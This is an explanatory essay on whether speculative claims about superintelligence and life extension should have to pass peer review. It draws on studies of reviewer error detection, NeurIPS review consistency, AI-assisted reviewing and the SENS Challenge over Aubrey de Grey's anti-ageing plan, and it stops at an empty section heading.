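# Should claims about superintelligence have to pass peer review?

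## The question and how peer review works

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by specialists, chosen by an editor, before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Many scientists treat it as the first test a claim must pass, and in the strictest version of this view, claims that have not passed may be ignored. "Unpublished research is no help to anyone," one person wrote in *How to read health news*, a thread on the health forum HealthUnlocked. The writer, who links to a guide by the British charity Sense about Science as "our" guide, argues that other scientists cannot repeat or use such work, and that society cannot base decisions about public safety on it because it has a high chance of being flawed. This attitude has spread beyond laboratories. In February 2012 the BBC adopted a policy that its online reporters should cite the published papers behind their stories,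 according to Scientific American's *Young Scientists Encourage the Public to Demand Peer Review*.

These campaigners were mostly thinking of medicine and public health. Their demand is harder to apply to superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, because nobody has one to examine. The same difficulty affects the intelligence explosion, which many writers call the singularity, a rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. It also affects much of transhumanism, the view that technology can and should greatly extend human lifespan and abilities. Claims in these areas are speculative. They concern future technology and rest on argument, models or extrapolation, and nobody can yet test them directly. Many of the best-known claims first appeared in books, blogs and institute reports.

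Sceptics usually make the demand for peer review, but others make it too. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that indefinite control of a superintelligence is impossible. According to the forum post *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he has challenged anyone who disagrees to prove their case to him mathematically or to publish a peer-reviewed paper with proofs.

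A reader can use publication to decide whether a claim is worth reading, believing or acting on, but the HealthUnlocked reply doesn't distinguish between these uses. Reading a paper takes an hour or so. Nobody can read everything, so publication in a journal helps readers choose, but so does a colleague's recommendation or a look at the first two pages. Deciding whether to believe a claim requires more. *I Don’t Know What to Believe* (2005), the Sense about Science leaflet behind much of the campaign, says that referees check a paper for validity, significance, originality and clarity. Of these, only validity bears directly on whether the paper's claim is true. The usual example of acting on published claims is a government agency. Peter Jutro of the US Environmental Protection Agency said in a statement printed by Science 2.0 that robust peer review helps ensure the quality of the science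 his agency uses for its decisions.

The answers may differ for the same claim. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. By a simple expected-cost calculation, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. An official who gives a warning a one in twenty chance of being right can therefore disbelieve it and still pay for any precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the loss. Those decisions would not change if referees persuaded the official that the chance was one in ten. But critics have good reason to be strict about how p was estimated, because anyone who sets L to human extinction can make p very small and still ask for money.

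### A manuscript's path

When an author submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor reads it first and may reject it without sending it to reviewers. This is called a desk rejection. The editors of the *European Accounting Review* ask whether an article fits the journal's aims, whether its content is sufficient and makes a worthwhile contribution, and whether it follows the format. Desk rejection is common. World Bank researchers compiled figures for several economics journals in 2017 and found rates from 21% to 66%. Because an article can be rejected at this stage for being sent to the wrong journal, a desk rejection alone is little evidence of whether its claim is true.

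If the manuscript passes the initial screening, the editor sends it to referees, usually between one and three. These specialists, who are mostly anonymous, work separately. Each writes a report on the manuscript's weaknesses and recommends acceptance, acceptance after changes, rejection with an invitation to resubmit, or outright rejection. Acceptance without changes is rare. The referees only advise the editor, who may consult another referee if the reports conflict sharply. The author then revises the text and answers the reports point by point, sometimes through several rounds, until the editor decides. Referees generally judge the manuscript as written and do not repeat the experiment.

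Peer review depends heavily on which reviewers the editor picks. The choice is fairly obvious for a paper on an enzyme, but an editor could reasonably send a paper on the intelligence explosion to a machine-learning researcher, an economist or a philosopher. Each would test a different step of the argument and take the other steps on trust.

Peer review does four distinct jobs. It filters papers, since most readers never see the ones an editor rejects. It improves them, because authors have to fix the problems referees raise, and the fixes remain even if the journal turns the paper down. It certifies them, so that outsiders know some specialists let the paper through. It also creates a permanent record, a fixed and dated text that critics can cite and editors can correct. Schintler, McNeely and Witte (2023), in *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review*, treat peer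 review as science's gatekeeper, its primary means of certifying knowledge, and the process that determines what enters the scientific record. The strong demand depends most on certification, which is open to doubt because referees in experiments have missed most of the errors planted in papers.

Other venues perform only some of these functions. In computer science, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. A programme committee gathers reports on all submissions by a fixed date, authors get a short time to reply, and the committee accepts or rejects each paper, so the process filters papers more than it improves them. University presses send book manuscripts to outside readers, and American presses must do so to be full members of their association, but a reader with four hundred pages to judge can hardly test every step. Trade publishers have no rule requiring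 outside review.

A preprint is a paper made public before, or without, peer review. It gives a claim a date and a stable text, and Schintler and colleagues note that scientists use preprint platforms to establish priority and blogs to reach a wider audience. A forum post can attract expert criticism within hours, but nobody has to provide it, the author need not answer it, and the text may change afterwards. Writers don't always choose an informal venue to avoid scrutiny. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute wrote *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) as an imaginary interview, and he explains there that he had first struggled with a conventional essay or paper.

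### How the ideas reached print

The usual starting point is I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on the Enigma code during the Second World War. His 1965 article gave the intelligence explosion its name, but he had already published the idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), an anthology of 123 short pieces he created for such ideas. The anthology began as a 1958 proposal for a periodical called *Half-Baked Ideas*, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought a book would be easier to organise.

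The anthology was refereed, but to a different standard. Good reports that during 1961 all the papers were "received, refereed, and edited", and he thanks Minsky and Oliver Selfridge for handling American papers, including most of those the editors rejected. An idea's "bakedness" depended on its potential value, the chance that somebody could bake it completely, its originality, interest, stimulation, conciseness, lucidity and liveliness. The Sense about Science list also includes originality and clarity, but it includes validity where Good's includes only a chance of turning out valid. "It is often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right," Good wrote. This standard let a good deal through, including twenty articles on extrasensory perception, according to the blog post *I. J. Good corner* (2025). Good introduced those articles "with some trepidation".

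Good's own contribution on machines, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), runs to a few pages. Good argued that once engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a little more money would buy a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, after which there would be an "explosive development in science". A note to the word "explosive" cites a 1951 page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* and a 1959 IBM research report, so the idea had already appeared in a learned journal, if only in passing. The associate editor added something like a referee's objection, a paragraph in square brackets warning that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

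The famous version grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, according to the footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a series of edited volumes from Academic Press, which dates the volume to January 1966. The series editors, Alt and Rubinoff (1964), had selected survey articles for the previous volume to give a balanced sample of the field and to stress the subjects of most active interest. For Good's volume, Alt and Rubinoff (1966) took up information retrieval and "ultraintelligent machines" because they believed such work was among the most active frontiers of the time. This shows that the editors were interested in the subject, but not that a specialist had judged the argument. Only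 about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages discuss ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the rest concerns memory, meaning and the brain.

Outside refereeing became common only around the middle of the twentieth century, and *Nature* made it a formal requirement in 1967 or 1973, depending on the account, so Good was not dodging a rule that everyone else obeyed. According to Penn State's *Thinking Out Loud*, a physicist named Honig was frustrated by "the canonical policy of established journals" towards his more speculative ideas. In 1977 he founded a journal for speculation, using some of his own savings, with a Nobel laureate on the board.

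Later writers on machine intelligence mostly published outside academic journals. Harvard University Press published Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge presented his essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version. Viking published Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as a trade book in 2005, and Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The general public learned of the idea chiefly through Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books.

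### What a referee could check

Speculative claims differ a good deal in how much a referee can check. They fall roughly into four kinds: theorems and conceptual arguments, quantitative forecasts, extrapolations from experiments, and narrative scenarios.

A referee can check a theorem's proof line by line and then ask whether its definitions fit anything outside mathematics. A conceptual argument can be checked in a similar but looser way. The standard example is Good's argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers took as the basic argument for his paper *The Singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. If it was itself the best machine people could design, it could therefore design one better than itself. Good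 concludes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A referee should object here, because the gains could shrink with each redesign. If the first adds 10 units of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the one before it, but the total gain never reaches 20. The argument needs a further premise about the size of the gains, and a competent referee could ask for it without knowing anything about future machines.

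Referees can question the data and method behind a quantitative forecast. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this on the steady improvement of hardware. He also reported that a minority at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain, while another conjecture left them as much as ten orders short. Those figures differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would take about 35 years at one doubling every eighteen months. That is longer than Vinge's 25-year window. Vinge conceded that on the pessimistic figure there might never be a singularity, but a referee could have asked him to show how his dates changed with the estimate. Good's 1962 forecast gives a referee less to check. He based his high estimate of the cost on the number of neurons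 in the human cortex and of dendrites on each, which a referee could check, and added that the estimate might be too high because electronic parts would work far faster than neurons. For the date, 1978, he offered only a guess, "for what it is worth".

Extrapolation from experiments extends existing results to systems that do not yet exist. In the same essay, Good pointed to programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, and expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for perhaps eight years. A referee can examine the experiments (what the program did, how often, and with how much help) and then the extrapolation from them. R. A. Fairthorne came close to this kind of review in a private message, which Good summarised in his notes. Fairthorne warned that experiments on artificial neural nets might be very misleading when the nets had too few parts, much as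 a small engineering model behaves differently from the full-sized machine. Further experiments with larger nets could provide evidence for or against this specific objection.

Scenarios are the hardest claims about superintelligence to referee. Good imagined the first two superintelligent machines, one American and one Russian, meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and deciding to join into a single machine. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a far longer story of the same kind. A referee can look for contradictions, check the figures the story relies on and judge whether each event could plausibly follow from the one before. But a story can be improbable even if each step is plausible. If ten events in a row each have an 80% chance given those before them, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. An author may fairly answer that the story was meant to help people prepare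 rather than to predict. The referee then has to judge whether it is useful, and specialists in machine learning have no obvious advantage in doing so.

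## What experiments show about peer review

The most direct way to find out what referees notice is to send them a paper with known mistakes. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and *The Peer Review Process*, a later overview, notes that none of them found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found.

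In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which they read before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, similarly concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

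These averages understate what a journal can catch, because a journal normally uses more than one referee. Suppose each of three referees independently had a 29% chance of noticing each major error, the average for the first *BMJ* paper. Together they would notice about 64% of the errors, or nearly six of the nine. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are easier to see than others and referees tend to notice the same ones. On the other hand, a reviewer who has found two good reasons to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking for others.

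Many reviewers did reach the right verdict. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper on the same trial, reported that 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection. That is a fair result for filtering, where one serious flaw is reason enough to reject a paper, but it is less reassuring for certification, because readers of an accepted paper want to know that no serious flaw remains. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, which means that patients were not fairly assigned to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it.

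Reviewers also seem to check positive results less carefully. Experimenters sent reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript, one reporting a positive result and the other no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect, and they scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both. A referee who already finds superintelligence plausible or absurd could easily make the same kind of mistake.

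### Two committees for the same paper

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, have twice tested whether a different set of referees would reach the same verdict, which planting errors doesn't show. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%.

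*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The result was nearly the same. Of 882 papers that went to two committees, both accepted 99 and exactly one accepted 203. Neither accepted the other 580, including 118 that were withdrawn by their authors after they saw the first reviews.

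The two committees accepted papers 401 times between them, and in 203 of those cases, or 50.6%, the other committee rejected the paper. A rerun would therefore have replaced about half the accepted papers, which are the only ones readers of the conference proceedings see. Across all papers, most of which were rejected, a rerun would have left most decisions unchanged, since the 203 disputed papers make up 23% of the total. Committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35% of all papers, and about 77% of the accepted ones would have changed. The 2014 experiment also found that about half would change, but it covered so few papers that the true share of acceptances that would survive a rerun could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

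A stricter standard would not have made the committees agree more. Each committee also picked the best papers for talks and other special attention. One chose 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on three.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of answers the reviewer described the paper as borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each had a flaw that the organisers considered fatal. Some authors also replied in detail only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which weakens the experiment.

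Cortes and Lawrence attribute much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from views that a paper's other reviewers did not share. They also warn that agreement is not a sign of accuracy, since two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and be useless. Still, a single acceptance or rejection at a conference like this is only weak evidence about a paper, and a critic who relies on it should know that another committee might well have decided differently.

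### Novel work and slow decisions

Defenders of informal publication say that journals are conservative. Some evidence for this comes from grant proposals, which, like speculative claims, describe something nobody has done yet. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 reviewers assessed 15 medical research proposals. A proposal counted as novel if it combined subject keywords that earlier papers had not combined. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, and so did proposals close to the reviewer's own field.

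Editors also reject papers that later become influential. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals rejected the 14 manuscripts that went on to be cited most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. On average, though, the papers they rejected were later cited less than the ones they accepted.

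The 2014 NeurIPS data show much the same pattern. The reviewers could recognise weak papers better than they could rank good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found later versions of 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and one of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Rejected papers with higher review scores tended to get somewhat more citations later (a correlation of 0.22, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match), but there was no significant relation between scores and citations among accepted papers.

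The two committees agreed even less about originality. The review form asked them separately to pick out papers that were "very different, original, or otherwise potentially impactful", and their answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for overall quality. An unusual paper's chances therefore depend more than most on who reviews it. None of this shows that the neglected papers were correct, since citations measure influence and a wrong paper about superintelligence could be cited many times.

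The complaint that journals are slow is easier to support. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals*, found an average of about nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and about eighteen in business and economics. Conferences are faster. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months from the submission deadline to its decisions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) allowed just over three months, from 1 August to 8 November, for a special conference track on AI alignment that included superintelligence among its topics, with the first rejections after six weeks. Even then, a claim about current AI systems can go out of date before a decision, and a rejected author has to start again elsewhere.

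### Reviews written by AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers again used planted errors to test reviewers, this time with AI systems as the reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial reviewing services. The best model caught 71 errors, and the worst system, a commercial service, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they often found different errors. The best model cost about 30 cents a paper.

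The 71% and the *BMJ* reviewers' 29% do not show that machines review better than people, because no human reviewers took Litvak's test and the errors were of a different kind. The best model also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about fifty for each, and Litvak did not check how many of them were correct. An author who received fifty objections, of which seven concerned planted errors, would still have to work out which ones mattered. Another AI model did the scoring, and a person only spot-checked it.

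The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case Litvak had removed a paper's statement that its authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. A careful referee would ask whether the authors had left out unfavourable measurements, but no system flagged this possibility.

Other tests have produced much lower scores. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each. A reviewer succeeded only if its list of weaknesses mentioned the error. Three systems built on a large openly available model caught between 15% and 21% of the errors, and the paper's own new system caught 27%. The new system sometimes identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. Different models and different errors probably explain part of the gap between these results and Litvak's. The instructions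 also matter. *FLAWS* (2025), another test of this kind, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked simply to review a paper but did better when asked specifically for errors. It also cites evidence that people judge each criterion less well when they have to judge several at once.

The largest trial in real use was at the main AAAI conference for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for less than a dollar a paper. The system gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely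 to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The survey collected opinions from people who chose to answer, and did not measure how many errors either kind of reviewer found.

AI can also help human referees. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in which an AI system suggested ways to make more than 20,000 reviews clearer and more useful. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Relying on AI for the verdict would be riskier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that changing only a paper's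 wording could raise an AI reviewer's scores.

The main change since the older experiments is that a first check is now cheaper and faster. Authors no longer have to rely only on three referees who each miss most of the errors, and a blogger or an institute can buy the same check without submitting to a journal. The NeurIPS finding about arbitrary verdicts still stands. Only 14% of the committee members who answered the AAAI survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

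### What absence from journals tells a reader

The strict critic draws a conclusion from a claim's absence from journals. How strongly that absence supports the conclusion depends on what authors do, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose 1,000 papers are submitted to journals, and 100 of them (10%) are sound. If the journals accept 60% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones, they publish 60 sound papers and 180 unsound ones. A published paper then has a 25% chance of being sound, up from 10% before review. The journals reject 40 sound papers and 720 unsound ones, so a rejected paper has about a 5% chance of being sound, half the original figure.

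Now suppose that authors submit only one paper in ten, and are equally likely to submit sound and unsound ones. Journals receive 10 sound papers and 90 unsound ones, and publish 6 and 18 of them, respectively. A published paper still has a 25% chance of being sound. But 94 sound papers and 882 unsound ones remain unpublished, so an unpublished paper has about a 9.6% chance of being sound (94 in 976). This is so close to the 10% chance for all papers that a reader learns almost nothing from knowing that a paper is unpublished.

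In general, if a share s of authors submit, non-publication multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by

(1 − 0.6s) / (1 − 0.2s).

This factor is 0.5 when s is 1 and about 0.96 when s is 0.1. A claim's absence from journals is evidence against it only to the extent that people who make such claims try to publish them there.

A critic can object that some authors may avoid journals because they know their work is weak. Suppose researchers submit half of all sound papers but only one in twenty unsound ones. An unpublished paper then has about a 7% chance of being sound, so being unpublished is some evidence against it even though few authors submit. The suspicion is reasonable, but the critic needs evidence about why those authors stayed away. If they wanted a wider audience or a quicker hearing, that would not show that their claims are weak.

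Resubmission also changes what publication indicates. If every author tries up to three journals, and each journal decides independently, about 94% of sound papers and 49% of unsound ones are eventually published. The chance that a published paper is sound falls to about 18%, and the chance for an unpublished one falls to little more than 1%. When everybody in a field keeps resubmitting, publication is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is sound, and failure to publish anywhere is stronger evidence that it is not. Writing on superintelligence mostly hasn't gone through repeated submission, and much of it bypassed journals, so the fact that a piece is unpublished is weaker evidence against it.

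### From medicine and machine learning to the future

All these experiments used papers with data, methods or proofs. The *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the errors even though they were reading research whose methods have well-known rules. Definite rules do seem to help. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study of 119 manuscripts reporting medical trials. Novices using an online tool based on a standard reporting checklist classified an average of 6.39 of nine items correctly, against 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. Reviewers have no comparable checklist for an argument that machines will redesign themselves.

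Any faults in such an argument are also likely to be the kinds that reviewers handle worst. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion lacks a premise about the size of successive gains. That is an omission, like the seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test. Other arguments start from a mistaken picture of how intelligence or technology works. A small preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into journals, examined reviews of 12 *BMJ* articles by 45 reviewers. The review process received a median score of 4.5 for its handling of errors in the studies themselves and 2 for its handling of faults in the underlying model on which each study rested. Philosophers may do better, since examining premises is their job, but none of these experiments tested them.

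These results apply best to the parts of a speculative paper that resemble ordinary research, such as a theorem about superintelligent agents, the data behind a forecast or the experiments behind an extrapolation. Referees can find errors in these parts, and will sometimes miss them, as they do in machine-learning papers. For scenarios and the choice of assumptions in a forecast, the closest evidence is that NeurIPS reviewers agreed poorly on originality. Referees may well agree even less on questions that no result can settle.

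If so, the acceptance rates in the worked example overstate how well referees can judge these claims. Suppose referees of speculative papers accepted 40% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Acceptance would then raise the chance that a paper is sound only from 10% to about 13%. Nobody has measured these rates for papers about superintelligence, and measuring them would require knowing which papers were sound. But a referee's objection can be useful even when the verdict is close to chance, because a reader can check whether a premise is missing.

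## Life extension: the SENS challenge and journals run by transhumanists

In 2005 and 2006, specialists on ageing wrote objections to Aubrey de Grey's speculative plan to end ageing, de Grey answered them, and a panel of outsiders judged the exchange. De Grey, who trained in computer science and worked in the genetics department at Cambridge, called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Senescence is the body's decline with age. He proposed to repair the damage behind this decline at regular intervals instead of slowing its build-up. If each round of treatment kept patients alive until a better one arrived, some people now living might reach the age of a thousand.

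De Grey's plan began with nine categories of damage. He later reduced them to seven by folding hormonal and immune ageing into the others, according to García-Barranquero and Pérez-González's *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025). The seven include the loss of cells and the build-up of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and do harm. In *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, a sceptical profile for Technology Review, Sherwin Nuland reports that de Grey was confident there were only seven because nobody had discovered a new one in about twenty years. De Grey expected every repair to work in mice within ten years, and thought it might take only another ten to make them work in people.

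### The statement in EMBO Reports

De Grey did publish in academic journals. In *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress*, published in the molecular biology journal *EMBO Reports* in July 2005, he argued that open discussion among researchers on ageing would attract public interest and influence funding. That November the journal printed *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, in which Huber Warner and 27 other researchers called the plan "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. They also wished to "dissociate themselves" from people impressed by de Grey's ideas, according to *Keeping Our Ivory Tower Nicely Detached From Unpleasant Realities*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that supports life extension.

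Their main reason was that nobody had shown that any of de Grey's repairs, even on its own, could lengthen the life of any organism. They accused him of treating unsupported proposals as scientific ideas. They also warned of side effects from WILT, the most drastic part of the plan. WILT would delete the genes that cells need to lengthen their telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, so that cancers could not keep growing.

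Another objection was that the plan needs several unlikely things to succeed together. According to a summary of the critics' case on the reference site senescence.info, only about 20% of drugs succeed in clinical trials. If each of the seven repairs were attempted once, with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about one in 78,000. With ten independent attempts at each, it would be about 45%. The 20% figure is generous, since it applies to drugs that had already reached human trials. A referee could reasonably have asked de Grey how many attempts he expected each repair to need and how long they would take, because his timetable depended on both.

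De Grey replied in the same issue that his critics had confused science with engineering. In *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, de Grey (2005) pointed out that the parts of a car do not move when somebody pours burning petrol on them, and that nobody had blamed Henry Ford for failing to warn his customers of this. The comparison answers part of the objection, since removing one kind of damage might not lengthen life while six others remained. But an engineer can test a fuel pump on a bench, and the equivalent test for SENS would be to show that each repair safely removes its own kind of damage. De Grey could point to clinical trials of one repair, a drug that breaks the chemical links that stiffen arteries, but nobody had tried anything like WILT in a whole adult animal.

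He also reported that other eminent researchers had declined to sign the statement, and that many of them had attended his recent conference, while none of the 28 signatories had. If so, the statement showed that 28 specialists rejected SENS, but not how opinion was divided among those who had looked at it closely. The journal ran the statement as an editorial and the reply as correspondence. Journals don't usually send such pieces to referees, so the exchange was a public dispute between specialists and no substitute for a review of the plan.

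### The SENS Challenge

By June 2005, Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, had looked for a working researcher on ageing to debunk SENS but had not found one, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. In July he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist with publications on ageing who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, each pledged half the money. In his announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, Pontin wrote that specialists might have stayed silent either because they thought SENS too silly to spend time on or because they had rejected it without examining the details.

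The terms reversed the usual burden of proof, under which an author must persuade referees that a paper deserves publication. Critics who entered Pontin's challenge had to persuade judges that SENS did not deserve a hearing, and they were slow to enter. One critic of de Grey wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had urged the scientists behind the *EMBO Reports* statement to claim the money.

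The five judges were Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT; Anita Goel, who ran the company Nanobiosym; Vikram Kumar, a pathologist and software executive; Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft; and Craig Venter, a geneticist. None specialised in ageing. Technology Review received five submissions, three of which met the terms, according to its *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (2010), a repost of its July 2006 announcement of the result.

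The judges thought the most eloquent entry was *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, by Preston Estep, Kaeberlein and seven colleagues. Three of the nine, Gordon Lithgow, George Martin and Simon Melov, had also signed the *EMBO Reports* statement. The paper listed twenty features of pseudoscientific plans to extend life, including an aggressive timetable, reliance on technology that does not exist, the use of popular media to get round expert opinion, and accusations that opponents were costing lives. The last plainly referred to de Grey, whose July 2005 article had a full title ending in "and costing lives".

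Estep and colleagues drew up their list with de Grey's plan in mind, so the plan was bound to fit it. To find out whether the list identifies pseudoscience, someone would have to try it on early plans that later succeeded. In 1961 the Apollo programme also had an aggressive timetable and depended on machines that nobody had built. Estep and colleagues allowed that a few of these features proved nothing, but they made an exception for the first three, which concern claims to cure ageing. They held that any claim of a cure made before there was evidence that it worked, or a supported account of how ageing works, "must be pseudoscience". De Grey's plan failed this test as soon as he called it a cure, though the same plan might have passed if he had presented it as a series of experiments.

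Their case against WILT was better. WILT would require several separate gene deletions in each of several trillion cells, and the best methods then available fell many orders of magnitude short of doing this safely. Mice bred without working telomerase, the enzyme that lengthens telomeres, developed more cancers of certain types and died younger once their telomeres were as short as human ones. A competent referee would raise both points, and a reader can follow them without deciding whether SENS is pseudoscience.

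Charles Mobbs and Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student, wrote the other two eligible entries. A sympathiser of de Grey, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Further Writing on the SENS Challenge Materials* (2006), found Mobbs's case weak and Weinstein's mostly too vague. The exception was Weinstein's argument about how tissues become disordered, which he detailed only in his reply to de Grey's rebuttal.

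De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each entry, the challengers responded, and the judges considered all of it. Estep's team had accused him of ignoring evidence that mutations, and similar changes in how genes are switched on and off, contribute to ageing. De Grey answered that only one of the publications they cited covered three or more ages, and that its figures suggested the changes slowed down. Estep replied in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) that the figures showed gene activity increasing at every age in normal mice and levelling off only in mutant ones, and that another cited paper, on human twins, also covered many ages. His description does not quite settle whether the changes slowed down, because gene activity can increase at every age but at a falling rate. Readers could have checked this by comparing the slopes in the paper. According to Estep, the judges' summary did not mention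 any of this exchange.

### What the judges decided

The judges found that nobody had met the terms of the Challenge, but they also thought de Grey had not defended SENS convincingly. Myhrvold, writing for the panel, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", where interest and doubt were both reasonable. He criticised Estep's team for calling ideas unscientific without being able to show that they were. Most judges thought the team should have treated SENS as an engineering project, and Brooks had "no confidence" that the team understood engineering.

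Part of Myhrvold's summary answered a different question from the one Pontin had set. He wrote that Estep's team had not proved SENS false, but the terms did not require them to. Nobody can now disprove an astrologer's forecast for 2090, but that does not make it worth a learned debate. Conversely, scientists spend years on hypotheses that turn out to be wrong, and much of that time is well spent. Estep objected that his team had never tried to prove SENS wrong, since this is extremely hard to do with an untested plan that mixes real science with speculation. Venter kept closer to the question, writing that Estep's team had not shown SENS to be "unworthy of discussion", and that its supporters had "not made a compelling case for it".

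The verdict therefore concerned whether SENS was worth reading and arguing about. Myhrvold's personal view is more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe it. He said he would be surprised if de Grey was right in most of his claims. A plan can be worth discussing even if it is probably wrong. The judges' published reasons also did not recommend funding the research. De Grey brought up funding afterwards, in a newsletter reprinted as Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, where he described the Challenge as an invitation to show that discussing SENS in detail, "let alone funding it", was unwarranted.

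*Technology Review* paid its half of the prize, $10,000, to Estep's team for careful scholarship, and the team gave the money to the American Federation for Aging Research. The Methuselah Foundation paid nothing. Its director, David Gobel, told Live Science that the critics had lost and should have received no money (*One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*). He was still pleased with the Challenge because it had made people state their opinions of SENS on the record "instead of deriding it behind closed doors".

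### How SENS has fared

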